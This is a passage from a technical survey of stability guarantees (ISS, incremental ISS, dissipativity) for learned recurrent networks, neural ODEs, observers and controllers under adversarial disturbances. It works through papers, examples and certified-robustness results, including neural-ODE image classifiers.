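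h⁺ = f∘tanh(h) + i∘tanh(Wu + b),

where the gates f and i depend on both the input and the state. With bounded inputs and states, f stays below some f̄ < 1. Since |tanh(h)| ≤ |h|, each step shrinks the old state by at least the factor f̄ and adds at most ‖W‖|u| + |b|. The network is therefore ISS for every choice of weights, again with the bias as a constant input.

ISS does not imply incremental ISS. Consider a single unit with f close to zero, i = s(10h − 5), b = 2 and no input. It has one stable resting state near 0.01 and another near 0.95. If an attacker briefly pushes the state from the lower one past about 0.51, it settles at the upper one and stays there after the attack ends. ISS allows this because both resting states are within the bound for the bias.

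De Carli and colleagues give a condition on the weights for incremental ISS, but the networks they trained without a stability penalty consistently violated it. As an alternative, they propose the Decoupled-Gate Network, in which each layer's gates depend only on that layer's input. Two copies of a layer with the same input then have the same gates, so the difference between their states shrinks by at least a factor of f̄ at every step. This makes the network incrementally ISS for all weights. Later layers receive the states of earlier ones, so a deep network can still depend on past inputs in complicated ways.

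### Two continuous-time models from 2026

*Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics*, from June 2026, combines a structure that is stable by design with a correction that training only encourages to be stable. An encoder turns the physical state into a longer list ψ, which obeys

dψ/dt = K(ξ)ψ + B(ξ)u + r(ψ, u, ξ).

The variable ξ describes measurable conditions such as friction or payload, and r is a neural network that corrects the linear part. The matrix K has the form

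K = −½QᵀQ + S, with Sᵀ = −S.

S only rotates ψ, so without u and r the squared length |ψ|² changes at the rate −|Qψ|². It can't grow, and it shrinks if Q has full rank.

The correction r can undo this. The paper requires r to satisfy a sector condition, which with one coordinate means r lies between zero and a constant multiple of ψ, so r pushes ψ away from zero. If K = −0.5 and r = 0.6ψ, then dψ/dt = 0.1ψ and ψ diverges. The ISS theorem therefore assumes that a matrix inequality involving both K and r holds at the end of training, but the training loss only penalises violations of the Lyapunov condition.

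In the pendulum test, the rod length varied between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and a disturbance w = 0.3 sin(5t) began after two seconds. The bundle Koopman network followed the reference most closely, while an ordinary neural differential equation developed a persistent offset. The paper says that the size of the error matched its theoretical bound, but the printed bound uses the square root of the total energy ∫|w|²dt. For this disturbance that root is about 0.67 after ten seconds and 6.7 after a thousand, and it has no limit. The inequality in the proof,

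dV/dt ≤ −αV + γ|w|²,

gives a better result. By the comparison argument, V eventually falls to about γ sup|w|²/α or below, and sup|w| is only 0.3. (The printed bound also contains γ where the proof gives √γ, which makes it too small when γ is below 1.)

An adversary would push at the pendulum's natural frequency, which usually does more harm than pushing at 5 radians per second. For small swings, a hanging pendulum with a rod of 0.5 to 1.5 metres has a natural frequency between 2.6 and 4.4 radians per second.

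Across four simulated tasks, the matrix inequality held in 100 per cent of test episodes for the new network, compared with 94 per cent for a linear Koopman model fitted without constraints and checked afterwards. The linear model failed when changed conditions produced a slightly unstable matrix. The form of K prevents this failure, but the 100 per cent figure also depends on r and comes from a finite number of episodes. The new network was also more accurate, with an error of 0.101 on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, compared with 0.175 for the unconstrained model.

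*Adaptive Stability-Constrained Neural Differential Equations for Controlled Dynamical Systems with Unknown Inputs*, from August 2026, compares pairs of trajectories in a learned metric. A metric here is a positive definite matrix M(x, u) that determines how much each direction counts towards distance, and a second network learns it together with the equations of motion. Let m₁ and m₂ be lower and upper limits on the eigenvalues of M. If nearby trajectories approach each other at rate λ in this metric, then

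|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ √(m₂/m₁)·e^(−λt)|x₁(0) − x₂(0)| + (b_u sup|u₁ − u₂| + b_w sup|w₁ − w₂|)/(λ√m₁).

The constants b_u and b_w measure how strongly controls and disturbances act in the metric. To bound the effect of an attack, let x₁ be the attacked trajectory and x₂ the unattacked one. If both have the same start and controls, and the disturbance of size D can act in any direction, the deviation is at most √(m₂/m₁)·D/λ. With D = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.2 when M is the identity, but 2 when m₂ is a hundred times m₁. A learned metric can make a proof possible where ordinary distance would not, but the bound is too loose to use if m₂/m₁ is too large.

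M is positive definite by construction, but training enforces the contraction rate only through a penalty at sampled points. The rate of change of M also depends on the rate of change of u, so an abrupt command makes the metric jump. The theorem doesn't cover that jump without a separate check. The paper contains no experiments, and its tables and curves show values labelled as placeholders, so there is no evidence yet about how well the method works.

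### Observers and false measurements

Controllers often need state variables that no sensor measures. An observer estimates them by running a model alongside the machine and correcting it with the measurements. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, train an observer of the form

dz/dt = f(z, u) + L(z, u, y),

where z is the estimate, y the measurement and L a correction that is zero when y agrees with z.

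Suppose for now that the model f is exact. The real state x then also solves the observer's equation when the measurements are correct, because the correction is zero. So the real state and the estimate are two trajectories of the same system, and their inputs differ only by the errors in the u and y that the observer receives. If that system is incrementally ISS, bounded errors in u and y can cause only a bounded estimation error.

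For an imperfect model, Bae and colleagues prove that, apart from a decaying transient, |x − z| is at most

√(ρ_u/(αε)) sup|u error| + √(ρ_y/(αε)) sup|y error| + √(Δ/(αε)).

The designer chooses the constants α, ε, ρ_u and ρ_y. The last term, Δ, accounts for imperfect learning. It contains the largest error of f over the training region, multiplied by a bound on the slope of V. The Lyapunov condition involves two trajectories, so the training procedure first computes corrections from both and projects them onto the set that satisfies the condition. In use, the observer has access only to its own trajectory, so its correction L can only approximate the projected ones. Δ also includes the largest difference between L and the projected corrections.

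The first test used the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three state variables, one of which the observer measured. With ρ_y = 2, α = 1 and ε = 0.2, a sensor attack of size 1 adds at most about 3.2 to the bound. A learning error of Δ = 0.01 would add about 0.22. This term grows with the square root of Δ, so cutting it to 0.022 would require a Δ a hundred times smaller. Bae and colleagues give no value of Δ for their trained networks, so the total bound is unknown.

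After the first time unit, the root-mean-square error was 0.98 without noise, compared with 1.65 for an earlier type of learned observer. With Gaussian measurement noise of standard deviation 1, the errors rose to 2.48 and 2.59, so most of the advantage disappeared. The paper does not test a steady false reading, which, unlike this noise, would not partly average out.

### From the model to the real system

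Schoellig and colleagues mention that model error can be described as a bounded disturbance or as a probability distribution, but only the first is suitable for modeling an adversary.

Let the learned model, including its controller, be dx/dt = f(x), and suppose that dx/dt = f(x) + d satisfies the ISS inequality with functions β and γ. The real system is dx/dt = F(x) + w, where an adversary chooses w with |w| ≤ D. Suppose also that |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ e for every state with |x| ≤ R. As before, model error and attack add up to a single disturbance, F(x) − f(x) + w, whose size is at most D + e while |x| ≤ R. The real state therefore obeys the model's bound with this larger disturbance:

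|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(D + e).

This holds only until the state leaves the region where e is valid. But if

β(|x(0)|, 0) + γ(D + e) < R,

it never leaves. To get out it would first have to reach |x| = R, and until then the bound applies and keeps |x| below R. The gain γ must be the one for disturbances added to the equations of motion. A gain for the network's own inputs is not enough.

Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x and the real system is dx/dt = −x + 0.1x³ + w, with |w| ≤ D. For |x| ≤ 2, the model error 0.1x³ is at most 0.8 in magnitude. When a disturbance d is added to the model, |x| never exceeds the larger of |x(0)| and sup|d|. The real system is the model with d = 0.1x³ + w, so a real state that starts within 2 stays there if D + 0.8 < 2, or D < 1.2.

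An adversary who can push slightly harder can drive the real state to infinity. The restoring force x − 0.1x³ never exceeds 1.217 for positive x, so a constant push of 1.25 is enough. The model predicts that the same push moves the state to 1.25 and no further. A short test can easily miss the divergence, because a state that starts at zero spends more than 15 time units within 0.5 of 1.8, where it seems almost to have settled, before it diverges.

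For a trained network, e is the largest error over the whole region, while the accuracy figures in these papers are averages over test data.

Recurrent networks face a more basic obstacle, because F(x) − f(x) makes sense only if the model and the real system have the same state variables. The hidden state of a GRU has no physical meaning, and engineers fit the network to inputs and outputs alone. Its ISS bound limits the network's predictions, but it does not bound the tanks or the reactor, even if the network predicts the test data perfectly. Bae and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the dynamics in physical coordinates from measured states and rates of change, but their theorem still assumes that the real state and the estimate both stay in the training region.

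### The cost in accuracy, and systems that are not stable

Bonassi and colleagues tested their GRU on a simulation of four connected water tanks. On a scale where a perfect prediction scores 100 per cent, the network scored 97.05 per cent with the incremental condition and 97.21 per cent without it. Training with the condition took 640 passes through the data instead of 383. They conclude that the condition does no harm as long as the real system is stable, as the tanks are.

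The loss of accuracy can be larger on real measurements. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) derived similar conditions for a simpler network with two-thirds of a GRU's weights per layer in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*. They tested it on the Silverbox, an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a nonlinear spring. On the full test sequence, the stable network had an error of 6.88 millivolts, compared with 24.38 for a stable GRU and 2.80 for an unconstrained GRU from an earlier survey. De Carli and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but their stable network's error is about two and a half times that of the unconstrained GRU. Some of the difference may come from the architecture and the training, since they report no unconstrained version of their own network on this test.

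In 30 training runs on a simulated pH reactor, unconstrained networks never satisfied the incremental condition. With a penalty and a stable starting point, the simpler network satisfied it in 85 per cent of training passes, with slightly lower accuracy. Projecting the weights onto a stable set after every update raised this figure to over 90 per cent but made the predictions much worse.

De Carli and colleagues do not assume that the real system is stable. They write that, for control, one wants the best stable approximation of it. Using a stable model is risky when the real system is slowly unstable. Suppose the real system is dx/dt = 0.1x + u and the engineer fits a model dx/dt = −ax + u with a > 0. With u = 0, the real state grows by 10.5 per cent in one time unit, so a model with a very small a is only about 10 per cent off at the end of a short run. After 50 time units, the real state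 is 148 times its initial size, while the model's state has shrunk. An engineer who relied on the model might well decide that the system needs no controller.

An engineer with a valid error bound can detect the mistake by checking the transfer condition. For |x| ≤ R, the model error reaches (0.1 + a)R, and the model's gain is 1/a. Even without an attack, the bound on the state is therefore at least (0.1 + a)R/a, which exceeds R for every R and every a, so the condition fails.

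These models also cannot represent some kinds of stable behaviour. The circuit model of Yang and colleagues has exactly one resting state for each constant input, so it cannot represent a memory cell that holds either a 0 or a 1 under the same input. The adaptive model has the same limitation if it contracts everywhere. A short pulse could permanently flip a real memory cell, but such a network fitted to that cell would return to its single resting state after every attack.

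## Learned controllers and certificates tested against an explicit adversary

Most tests of learned controllers use random noise or one fixed disturbance, even when the underlying theorem covers every disturbance up to some size. Some researchers instead specify which signals an adversary controls, what the adversary knows, and how large or frequent the attacks can be. They then try to prove that a learned controller or certificate holds against that adversary.

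### A neural policy under constant attack

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019), the adversary can falsify measurements and disturb the state at every time step indefinitely, but the size of each disturbance is limited. The goal is to prove that the state, the measurements and the commands stay within given bounds. As with ISS, the proof covers every sequence of disturbances within the size limit, so it holds even if the adversary knows the controller, the dynamics and the current state.

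The proof first uses neural network verification tools, originally developed for image classifiers, to bound the controller's output for every measurement in a chosen range. It then uses linear control theory to calculate the largest measurements that these outputs and the attack can cause together. If those lie within the chosen range, the system's measurements never leave it. The algorithm starts with a small range and enlarges it until this condition holds or the state exceeds its limit. If the system is unstable without control, the algorithm first separates out a linear part of the controller that stabilises the system, then applies the calculation to the remainder.

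A controller that rounds its commands shows the advantage over older methods. Let the next state be

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

and let the controller round −0.7x to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The command is then −0.7x plus a rounding error r of at most 0.05, so x⁺ = 0.5x + r + w. If |x| ≤ 0.3, the next state has size at most 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.3. A state that starts at zero therefore never exceeds 0.3.

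The older approach uses only the largest ratio of r to x. This ratio reaches 0.7 because the controller rounds commands smaller than 0.05 to zero. The loop x⁺ = 0.5x + r can turn a constant r into a state twice as large. The small-gain test therefore fails, since 0.7 × 2 is more than 1. Wang and colleagues prove that their method succeeds whenever the older one does.

The method guarantees only that the state stays bounded. When |x| is below about 0.07, the rounding controller does nothing, and the state grows by 20 per cent per step even without an attack. This growth matters once an attack stops, because the state then has no guarantee of returning to zero. Wang and colleagues argue that it hardly matters against a persistent attacker, who keeps the state away from zero anyway.

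The test used a small network that balances a simulated pole on a cart, while the adversary falsified the pole's measured angle. The older approach could certify measurement errors of at most 0.014 degrees. With the pole allowed to lean up to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees. The comparison favours the older approach, because its Lipschitz constant was estimated by sampling and may have been too small. At that lean limit, neither certificate covers an attacker who can shift the reading by 0.1 degrees.

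The main experiments used a linearised cart-pole model. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues learned the model from 100 short runs with random commands and estimated its error by resampling those runs. The certified limits were close to those for the linearised model, but they hold only if the resampling estimate covers the true error.

### An attack that random tests miss

Wang and colleagues also designed an attack. In a linear loop, the state at a given time is a weighted sum of all past disturbances. The worst attack gives each disturbance its full size and the same sign as its weight. For x⁺ = −0.9x + w with |w| ≤ 1, the weights alternate in sign. A constant disturbance of 1 makes the state settle near 0.53, while one that alternates between 1 and −1 drives its magnitude towards 10. If the signs are chosen by coin flip, the state is typically about 2.3 from zero.

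The cart-pole has a similar resonance. With false readings of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random attacks never moved the pole by more than 0.073 degrees. The designed attack moved it by 0.44 degrees within 50 seconds, six times as far. This attack is not optimal, because it ignores the nonlinear part of the controller.

### How much data a robust certificate needs

In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) asked how many recorded runs it takes to learn a Lyapunov function V that an adversary cannot invalidate. The runs start from random states, and V must decrease at a chosen rate η along each one.

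The adversary changes the equations of motion while the system runs, by adding one or both of two kinds of disturbance. An additive disturbance has size at most ε at every moment, and V then needs to decrease only outside a neighbourhood of zero. A Lipschitz disturbance has size at most ε|x|, which models fitting errors that vanish at the equilibrium. In either case, V must meet its decrease condition under the worst permitted disturbance, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows both V and the state.

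Without an adversary, the probability that V fails on a new random run is roughly k/n, where n is the number of training runs and k is V's effective number of adjustable parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary changes this probability only by constant factors. They contrast this with image classification, where learning to resist attacks can require more data than ordinary learning.

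The result relies on an exponential version of incremental ISS. Let x(t) follow the undisturbed system and y(t) the same system with a disturbance d. The assumption is that

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ βe^(−ρt)|x(0) − y(0)| + γ∫e^(−ρ(t−s))|d(s)|ds,

with the integral running from 0 to t, even if d depends on both trajectories up to that time. The effect of every past push fades at rate ρ. If both runs start from the same state and |d| ≤ ε, the integral is at most ε/ρ, and the attacked run stays within γε/ρ of the undisturbed one. The adversary can therefore change what the learner sees only by a limited amount.

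A difference of only "constant factors" can still mean much more data. In the bound of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary adds a constant c to a term of about √k, so the number of runs grows roughly from k to (√k + c)². With k = 400, this is 56 per cent more data if c = 5, and 36 times as much if c = 100. For the additive adversary, a larger budget and a slower decay rate both increase c.

The Lipschitz budget must satisfy γε < ρ to stay within the system's stability margin, so that the adversary cannot make the state diverge.

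The theorem bounds a probability over random starting states, so it does not cover an adversary who also picks the start.

Finding the worst disturbance for a whole run is hard, so the pendulum experiment used a greedy adversary that pushes in the direction in which V increases fastest at each state. This maximises the projected disturbance at that instant but may not be the worst choice over the run. Training alternated between fitting V to the recorded runs and simulating the same runs again under the new attack.

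Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network for V on 1,000 runs of a damped pendulum hanging from its pivot. They then compared this V with one trained without attacks, using 1,000 new starting states and four changes to the dynamics. Two changes were attacks, one greedy and one pushing directly away from the equilibrium. The other two were modelling errors, one using a linearised pendulum and the other a mass and length 10 per cent too large. At the decay rate used in training, the V trained without attacks failed on every run under each change, while the adversarially trained V passed on every run. The wrong mass and length disturbed the pendulum more than the greedy attack did, so the training helped against more than the attack it used. The test covers only the 160 states recorded in each run, not the states between them.

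### Dissipativity

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, also train on attacks, but they then prove that the certificate holds throughout a region. Their certificate uses dissipativity, a property that generalises the energy balance of a physical system. A storage function V(x) ≥ 0, with V(0) = 0, plays the part of stored energy. The supply rate s(d, e) limits how much can flow in at each step, given the disturbance d and an output e that the engineer wants to keep small. The system is dissipative if

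V(x_K) − V(x_0) ≤ s(d_0, e_0) + … + s(d_(K−1), e_(K−1))

for every number of steps K and every permitted disturbance. With s = γ²|d|² − |e|², the sum of |e|² is at most V(x_0) plus γ² times the sum of |d|².

An ISS-Lyapunov function in dissipation form is a storage function V that satisfies the usual two-sided bound and has the supply rate θ(|d|) − α(|x|). The supply rate γ²|d|² − |e|² has this form if e is the whole state. In the experiment of Junnarkar and colleagues, e contains the angle and velocity of a pendulum but not the two internal variables of its controller, so the dissipation inequality alone does not prove ISS for the closed loop.

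The pendulum is inverted, and its motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. In the first test, the adversary adds up to 0.075 newton-metres to the torque at every step, a tenth of the motor's limit. In the second, he makes the motor up to 25 per cent stronger or weaker, and may change its strength from step to step. The certificate for each test consists of two conditions, which must hold for every permitted attack at every state in a sublevel set V ≤ ρ:

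- The next state is also in the set.
- V rises by no more than the supply rate allows.

The first condition makes the set forward invariant, so the adversary cannot push the pendulum to a state where the second condition might fail. It also provides most of the guarantee in the first test, where Junnarkar and colleagues set γ = 100. With a steady attack of 0.075, this γ permits a root-mean-square output of 7.5, which would be more than a full turn if all of it were angle.

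### Training on counterexamples

Junnarkar and colleagues train the controller and the storage function V together. V is a quadratic function multiplied by a neural network's output, which is kept between fixed positive limits (0.5 and 1.5 in the first test). V is therefore positive away from the equilibrium and grows without limit as the state moves away from it.

The training loss penalises violations of the two conditions at random points and at counterexamples. The program finds counterexamples by projected gradient descent, a standard way to attack image classifiers. It starts from a random state and attack, repeatedly changes both in the direction that brings them closest to a violation, and moves them back into the permitted range whenever a step takes them outside it. The program stores the worst points and trains on them again. The loss is also lower when V includes states just outside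 the initial region. Once the search has found no violations for several consecutive rounds, the program simulates runs from further out and enlarges the region to include those that converge.

Failing to find a violation does not prove that a condition holds everywhere. Suppose the state ranges from 0 to 4 and the condition fails only within 0.001 of one point. A thousand uniform random samples have about a 61 per cent chance of missing that interval entirely. Gradient steps help only if the slope outside the interval leads towards it. In more dimensions, the violation can occupy a far smaller share of the space.

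### Verification by branch and bound

The condition requires a certain quantity to be positive, and a verifier computes a lower bound on that quantity over a whole range of states at once. If the bound is positive, the condition holds at every state in the range, including those that nobody sampled. If it is negative, the bound may just be too loose, so the verifier splits the range and tries each part, a method called branch and bound.

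The earlier equation dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d with |d| ≤ 0.2 is simple enough to verify by hand. For positive x, the state moves towards zero under every permitted attack if

x − 0.2(x² + 1) > 0.

On a range from a to b, the left side is at least a − 0.2(b² + 1). For the range from 0.3 to 4.5, this lower bound is −3.95, which is too low to show whether the condition holds. Splitting the range at 0.7, 1.5, 2.5, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3 gives seven parts with lower bounds of 0.002, 0.05, 0.05, 0.12, 0.06, 0.002 and 0.05. All are positive, so the condition holds for every number between 0.3 and 4.5. Closer to 4.79, where the condition fails, the parts have to become smaller and smaller.

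Junnarkar and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a program that runs on a graphics processor and bounds the output of each layer of a neural network using the bounds on the layer before. The bounds cover the pendulum, the controller and the attack together. To find the largest region the program can certify, they repeatedly adjust ρ. For each value, they first run the quicker search for counterexamples. If it finds one, they reject the value. Otherwise, they run the full verification, which must succeed before they accept it.

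The table compares the certified regions, measured by their area in the plane of angle (radians) and angular velocity (radians per second).

| Method | Added torque | Uncertain motor strength |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

For the added torque, the final region is 78 times as large as the one from the matrix inequality. Most of that improvement comes from the verifier, which certified a region 51 times as large for the same controller and V. Training then increased the area by 52 per cent. With uncertain motor strength, the final region is only ten times as large as the baseline.

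The matrix inequality does badly because it replaces each nonlinear function with a range of slopes. For angles of up to 2 radians, sin θ equals θ times a number between 0.45 and 1. The proof has to hold even if that number changes arbitrarily from one step to the next, although in the real system θ determines it. The matrix method is much faster, however, taking about two seconds, compared with 32 minutes for the full procedure in the first test and nearly two hours in the second.

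In the first test, the search found no counterexample for a region of 13.1, but α,β-CROWN certified only 12.5. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to loose bounds for the more complicated trained V. The pendulum may well be safe in the remaining strip, but nobody has proved it.

Junnarkar and colleagues' proof leaves out a small ball around the equilibrium, with a radius of about 0.03, because α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities and the conditions become equalities at the equilibrium. They also estimate the box that encloses the region from samples, adding a small margin. If any part of the region lies outside that box, the verifier did not check it. The certificate applies to a pendulum of known mass and length that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, so for a real pendulum the budget also has to cover the model error.

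### Stabilising an unknown network under attack

The adversary has more opportunities when the engineer has to learn the system while he is already attacking it, because every attack also distorts the data. Yu, Ho and Wierman (2023), in *Online Adversarial Stabilization of Unknown Networked Systems*, consider a network of linear systems, such as the generators in a power grid:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w.

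The matrices A and B are unknown but belong to a known bounded set in which every model is controllable. The adversary chooses w at every step and may react to the state. No entry of w may exceed a known limit W in absolute value.

The standard approach is to identify the system matrices A and B first. Against an adversary, this requires inputs strong enough to stand out from the attacks, and the state of an unstable system may grow very large in the meantime. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues keeps a list of the conditions that the data impose on A and B. It designs a controller for one model that satisfies them all and uses it until a new observation rules that model out. It then switches to the Steiner point, a central point of the set of models that still satisfy the conditions.

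A system with one state variable shows why a wrong model can be good enough. Let x⁺ = ax + u + w with |w| ≤ 1, where the engineer knows only that a is between 0 and 3. He starts with the estimate 1.5 and applies u = −1.5x. If the estimate were right, the next state would be w, which has size at most 1. The engineer doesn't need to know that the estimate is wrong as long as |x| stays below 1, and he can tell that it is wrong as soon as |x| exceeds 1.

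Suppose a is 3 and x = 1. If the adversary pushes with full strength, the next state is 3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. Only a = 3 is consistent with this state, so the adversary has revealed a. A gentler push that takes the state to 1.1 rules out only values below 1.6, but it does little harm.

In more dimensions, a theorem about Steiner points limits the total distance that the estimate can move, so the adversary cannot mislead the algorithm for ever. Yu and colleagues use this to prove ISS. The state and the control are at most

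C(e^(−(t−t₀)/H)|x(t₀)| + sup|w|),

where H is the number of steps that the controller plans ahead. The constant C, however, grows like exp(n^(5/2)), where n is the number of state variables. For n = 2 this factor is about 290, and for n = 4 it is about 8 × 10¹³. In a second version of the algorithm, each part of the network uses only delayed information from its neighbours. The exponent then depends on the size of the neighbourhood and the delay rather than on the size of the whole network.

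Simulated performance was much better than the bound. The simulated system was a mass pushed by the controller, with two state variables. Its largest state, averaged over ten runs, was between 12 and 71, depending on the type of disturbance. An earlier method based on identification reached 5 × 10¹¹. The disturbances were two kinds of random noise and one that depended on the state, so the test does not show what the worst adversary could do.

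The guarantee also fails if W is too small. In the example with a = 3 and x = 1, a push of −2 takes the state to −0.5. An engineer who assumes a limit of 1 concludes that a is between 0 and 2, which excludes the true value. As with the pendulum's uncertainty set, later data cannot restore it.

### One controller for every system that fits the data

Chen, Bisoffi and De Persis (2024), in *Data-Driven Input-to-State Stabilization*, first collect records of the state, the input and the rate of change dx/dt, each with a bounded error that an adversary may choose. They then design a fixed controller that has to withstand disturbances of any size while it runs.

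Sontag's theorem turns a stabilising controller into one that is ISS, but its formula contains the system's own equations. The theorem gives a suitable controller for each system that fits the data, and the engineer cannot tell which of those systems is the real one. Chen and colleagues therefore look for one controller and one ISS-Lyapunov function that work for every system that fits the data.

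Consider dx/dt = ax + u with a single record: at x = 1 and u = 0, the measured rate is 1, with an error of at most 0.2. So a is between 0.8 and 1.2. Choose u = −2x and V = x²/2, and let the adversary add w to the command. Then

dV/dt = (a − 2)x² + xw ≤ −0.4x² + 0.625w²,

because the right side minus the left is (1.2 − a)x² + 0.4(x − 1.25w)². Neither term can be negative when a ≤ 1.2. One line therefore proves the ISS condition for every candidate system, every state and every attack. It also gives the gain: the lasting deviation is at most 1.25 sup|w|.

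An expression is never negative if it can be written as a sum of squares, and a computer can search for such a sum. Chen and colleagues do this for systems with polynomial equations, replacing the set of candidates with a slightly larger ellipsoid that is easier to handle. The search returns the controller, V and the comparison functions, from which an engineer can calculate a bound.

The engineer has to know in advance which powers and products of the state variables can appear in the equations. Including extra ones is safe, but it slows the search and may keep it from finding a solution. The sine term in a pendulum's equations is not a polynomial, so a polynomial approximation of it is accurate only in a limited region. As with the corrupted derivative data for the earlier pendulum, the guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the measurement errors.

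### Rare attacks of any size

Some adversaries make it impossible to identify the system. If an adversary adds 0.5x to dx/dt = −x at every moment, the data are the same as those of dx/dt = −0.5x, and no method can tell the two systems apart. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't need to find the true system. Kim, Fang and Lavaei (2026), in *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, want to find it, or at least to learn how its recent inputs determine its output, so they limit how often the adversary can act.

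At each step, there is a probability p that the adversary gets a chance to attack. He then knows the entire history, and his attacks can be very large and always point in the same direction. Kim and colleagues justify this model by assuming that detectors catch and correct most attacks, so only a few get through.

The model predicts each output from the current input and the last τ inputs. An attack directly disturbs the next τ outputs, so an output is clean if the previous τ steps were free of attacks. If p is the probability of an attack at each step, this happens with probability at least (1 − p)^τ, which is above one half when p < 1/(2τ). Most outputs are then clean apart from small errors.

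Kim and colleagues exploit this majority by choosing the model that minimises the sum of the absolute prediction errors. Least squares, the more common method, minimises the sum of the squared errors. If five outputs should all be 1 but attacks change two of them to 101, least squares gives the mean, 41, while minimising the absolute errors gives the median, 1.

The proof assumes that the influence of old states, inputs and attacks shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per step, much like the incremental stability that Zhang and colleagues require. The remaining error is proportional to ρ^τ, apart from factors that grow more slowly. More data does not eliminate this error, because the model omits everything older than τ steps. With ρ = 0.8 and τ = 10, ρ^τ is 0.11 and the method tolerates attacks in up to 5 per cent of steps. Doubling τ reduces ρ^τ to 0.012 but halves the tolerable rate. Kim and colleagues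 also prove that no method can improve on ρ^τ in the worst case, although their proof allows the attacks to grow with the length of the record.

In a simulated system with 100 state variables, the inputs were around 10 and the attacks averaged 300 or 1,000, depending on the sign of each variable. The new method came close to recovering the system, while least squares failed. In a simulated power grid, the adversary watched the power that the controller fed into each generator and occasionally added a large amount in the same direction. The new method again had a smaller error than least squares. Both tests kept the attack rate just below the limit of 1/(2τ), so they don't show how quickly the method gets worse when more attacks get past the detectors.

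## Image classifiers built as differential equations

A differential equation can also classify images. The image sets the initial state, the state evolves for a fixed time, and the endpoint determines the label. An attacker who makes a small change to the image moves the initial state, and a stability bound limits how far the endpoint can move as a result. Classifiers of this kind resisted the attacks in their first tests, but stronger attacks have since overcome much of that resistance.

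### An image as an initial state

A residual network, a standard type of deep image classifier, updates its state z layer by layer as z⁺ = z + f(z). As the steps shrink, this becomes dz/dt = f(z), a neural ODE. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) call their version SODEF in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. In SODEF, an ordinary network first turns the image into a list of features, z(0). The neural ODE then runs until time T, and a linear layer turns z(T) into a score for each class.

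In a common test, the attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker changes nothing while the state evolves, so the gain term of the ISS inequality is zero and only the decaying term remains. In its incremental form, that term bounds the distance between the clean trajectory and the attacked one. If trajectories converge exponentially at rate 1 for 3 units of time, the distance between them is multiplied by e^(−3), or about 0.05. A change of 8/255 (about 0.031) in the initial state then shrinks to about 0.0016.

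The initial state may move much further than any single colour value does. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values, and changing them all by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The feature extractor can enlarge the change further, and a twentyfold enlargement would cancel the contraction. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, found that the difference between clean and attacked images grew about 747-fold from input to output in an ordinary 18-layer residual network, equivalent to growth of 44 per cent per layer.

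### One equilibrium and many classes

An undisturbed ISS system has only one equilibrium, so an ISS classifier that ran for long enough would give every image the same endpoint. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the initial states of a typical cat and a typical dog are 1 apart, and distances shrink exponentially at rate 1. After a time of 3, the attacker's perturbation has shrunk from 0.031 to 0.0016, but the cat and the dog are now only 0.05 apart, so the perturbation is still 3 per cent of the distance between them.

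A useful classifier therefore has to bring trajectories together within a class and keep the classes apart. The equation dz/dt = z − z³ does this for two classes. It has stable equilibria at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, and the sign of z(3) can serve as the label. A state that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.9963. If an attack lowers the start by 0.031, the state ends at 0.9956, so the gap between the original and attacked states shrinks from 0.031 to 0.0007. A state that starts at 0.02 ends at 0.37, but the same attack moves the start to −0.011 and the endpoint to −0.22, which flips the label and widens the gap 19-fold.

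Any guarantee must therefore be local, covering only images whose initial states are further from the boundary between classes than the attack can reach. Running the equation for longer doesn't move that boundary. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) makes the same point about trained networks. These exponents measure how fast nearby trajectories separate, and they should be large at the class boundaries because classification pushes the two sides in opposite directions. The paper proposes suppressing large exponents during training. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) instead adds a penalty that favours contraction, and reports good results on noisy and attacked images. Either penalty works against a training loss that rewards pushing the classes apart.

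Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, argue that a single global equilibrium shrinks the margins between classes. They tested one such design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. It labelled 90.03 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 91.45 per cent for an unconstrained neural ODE. This loss of accuracy is small, probably because the state evolves for only one time unit and never gets close to the equilibrium.

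### SODEF: stable resting points near the features

SODEF has many equilibria. Its training loss includes three penalties evaluated at the features of the training images. One keeps f(z(0)) small, so that the features lie close to equilibria. The other two push each diagonal entry of f's Jacobian to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A matrix with both properties has only eigenvalues with negative real parts, so an equilibrium with such a Jacobian attracts nearby states.

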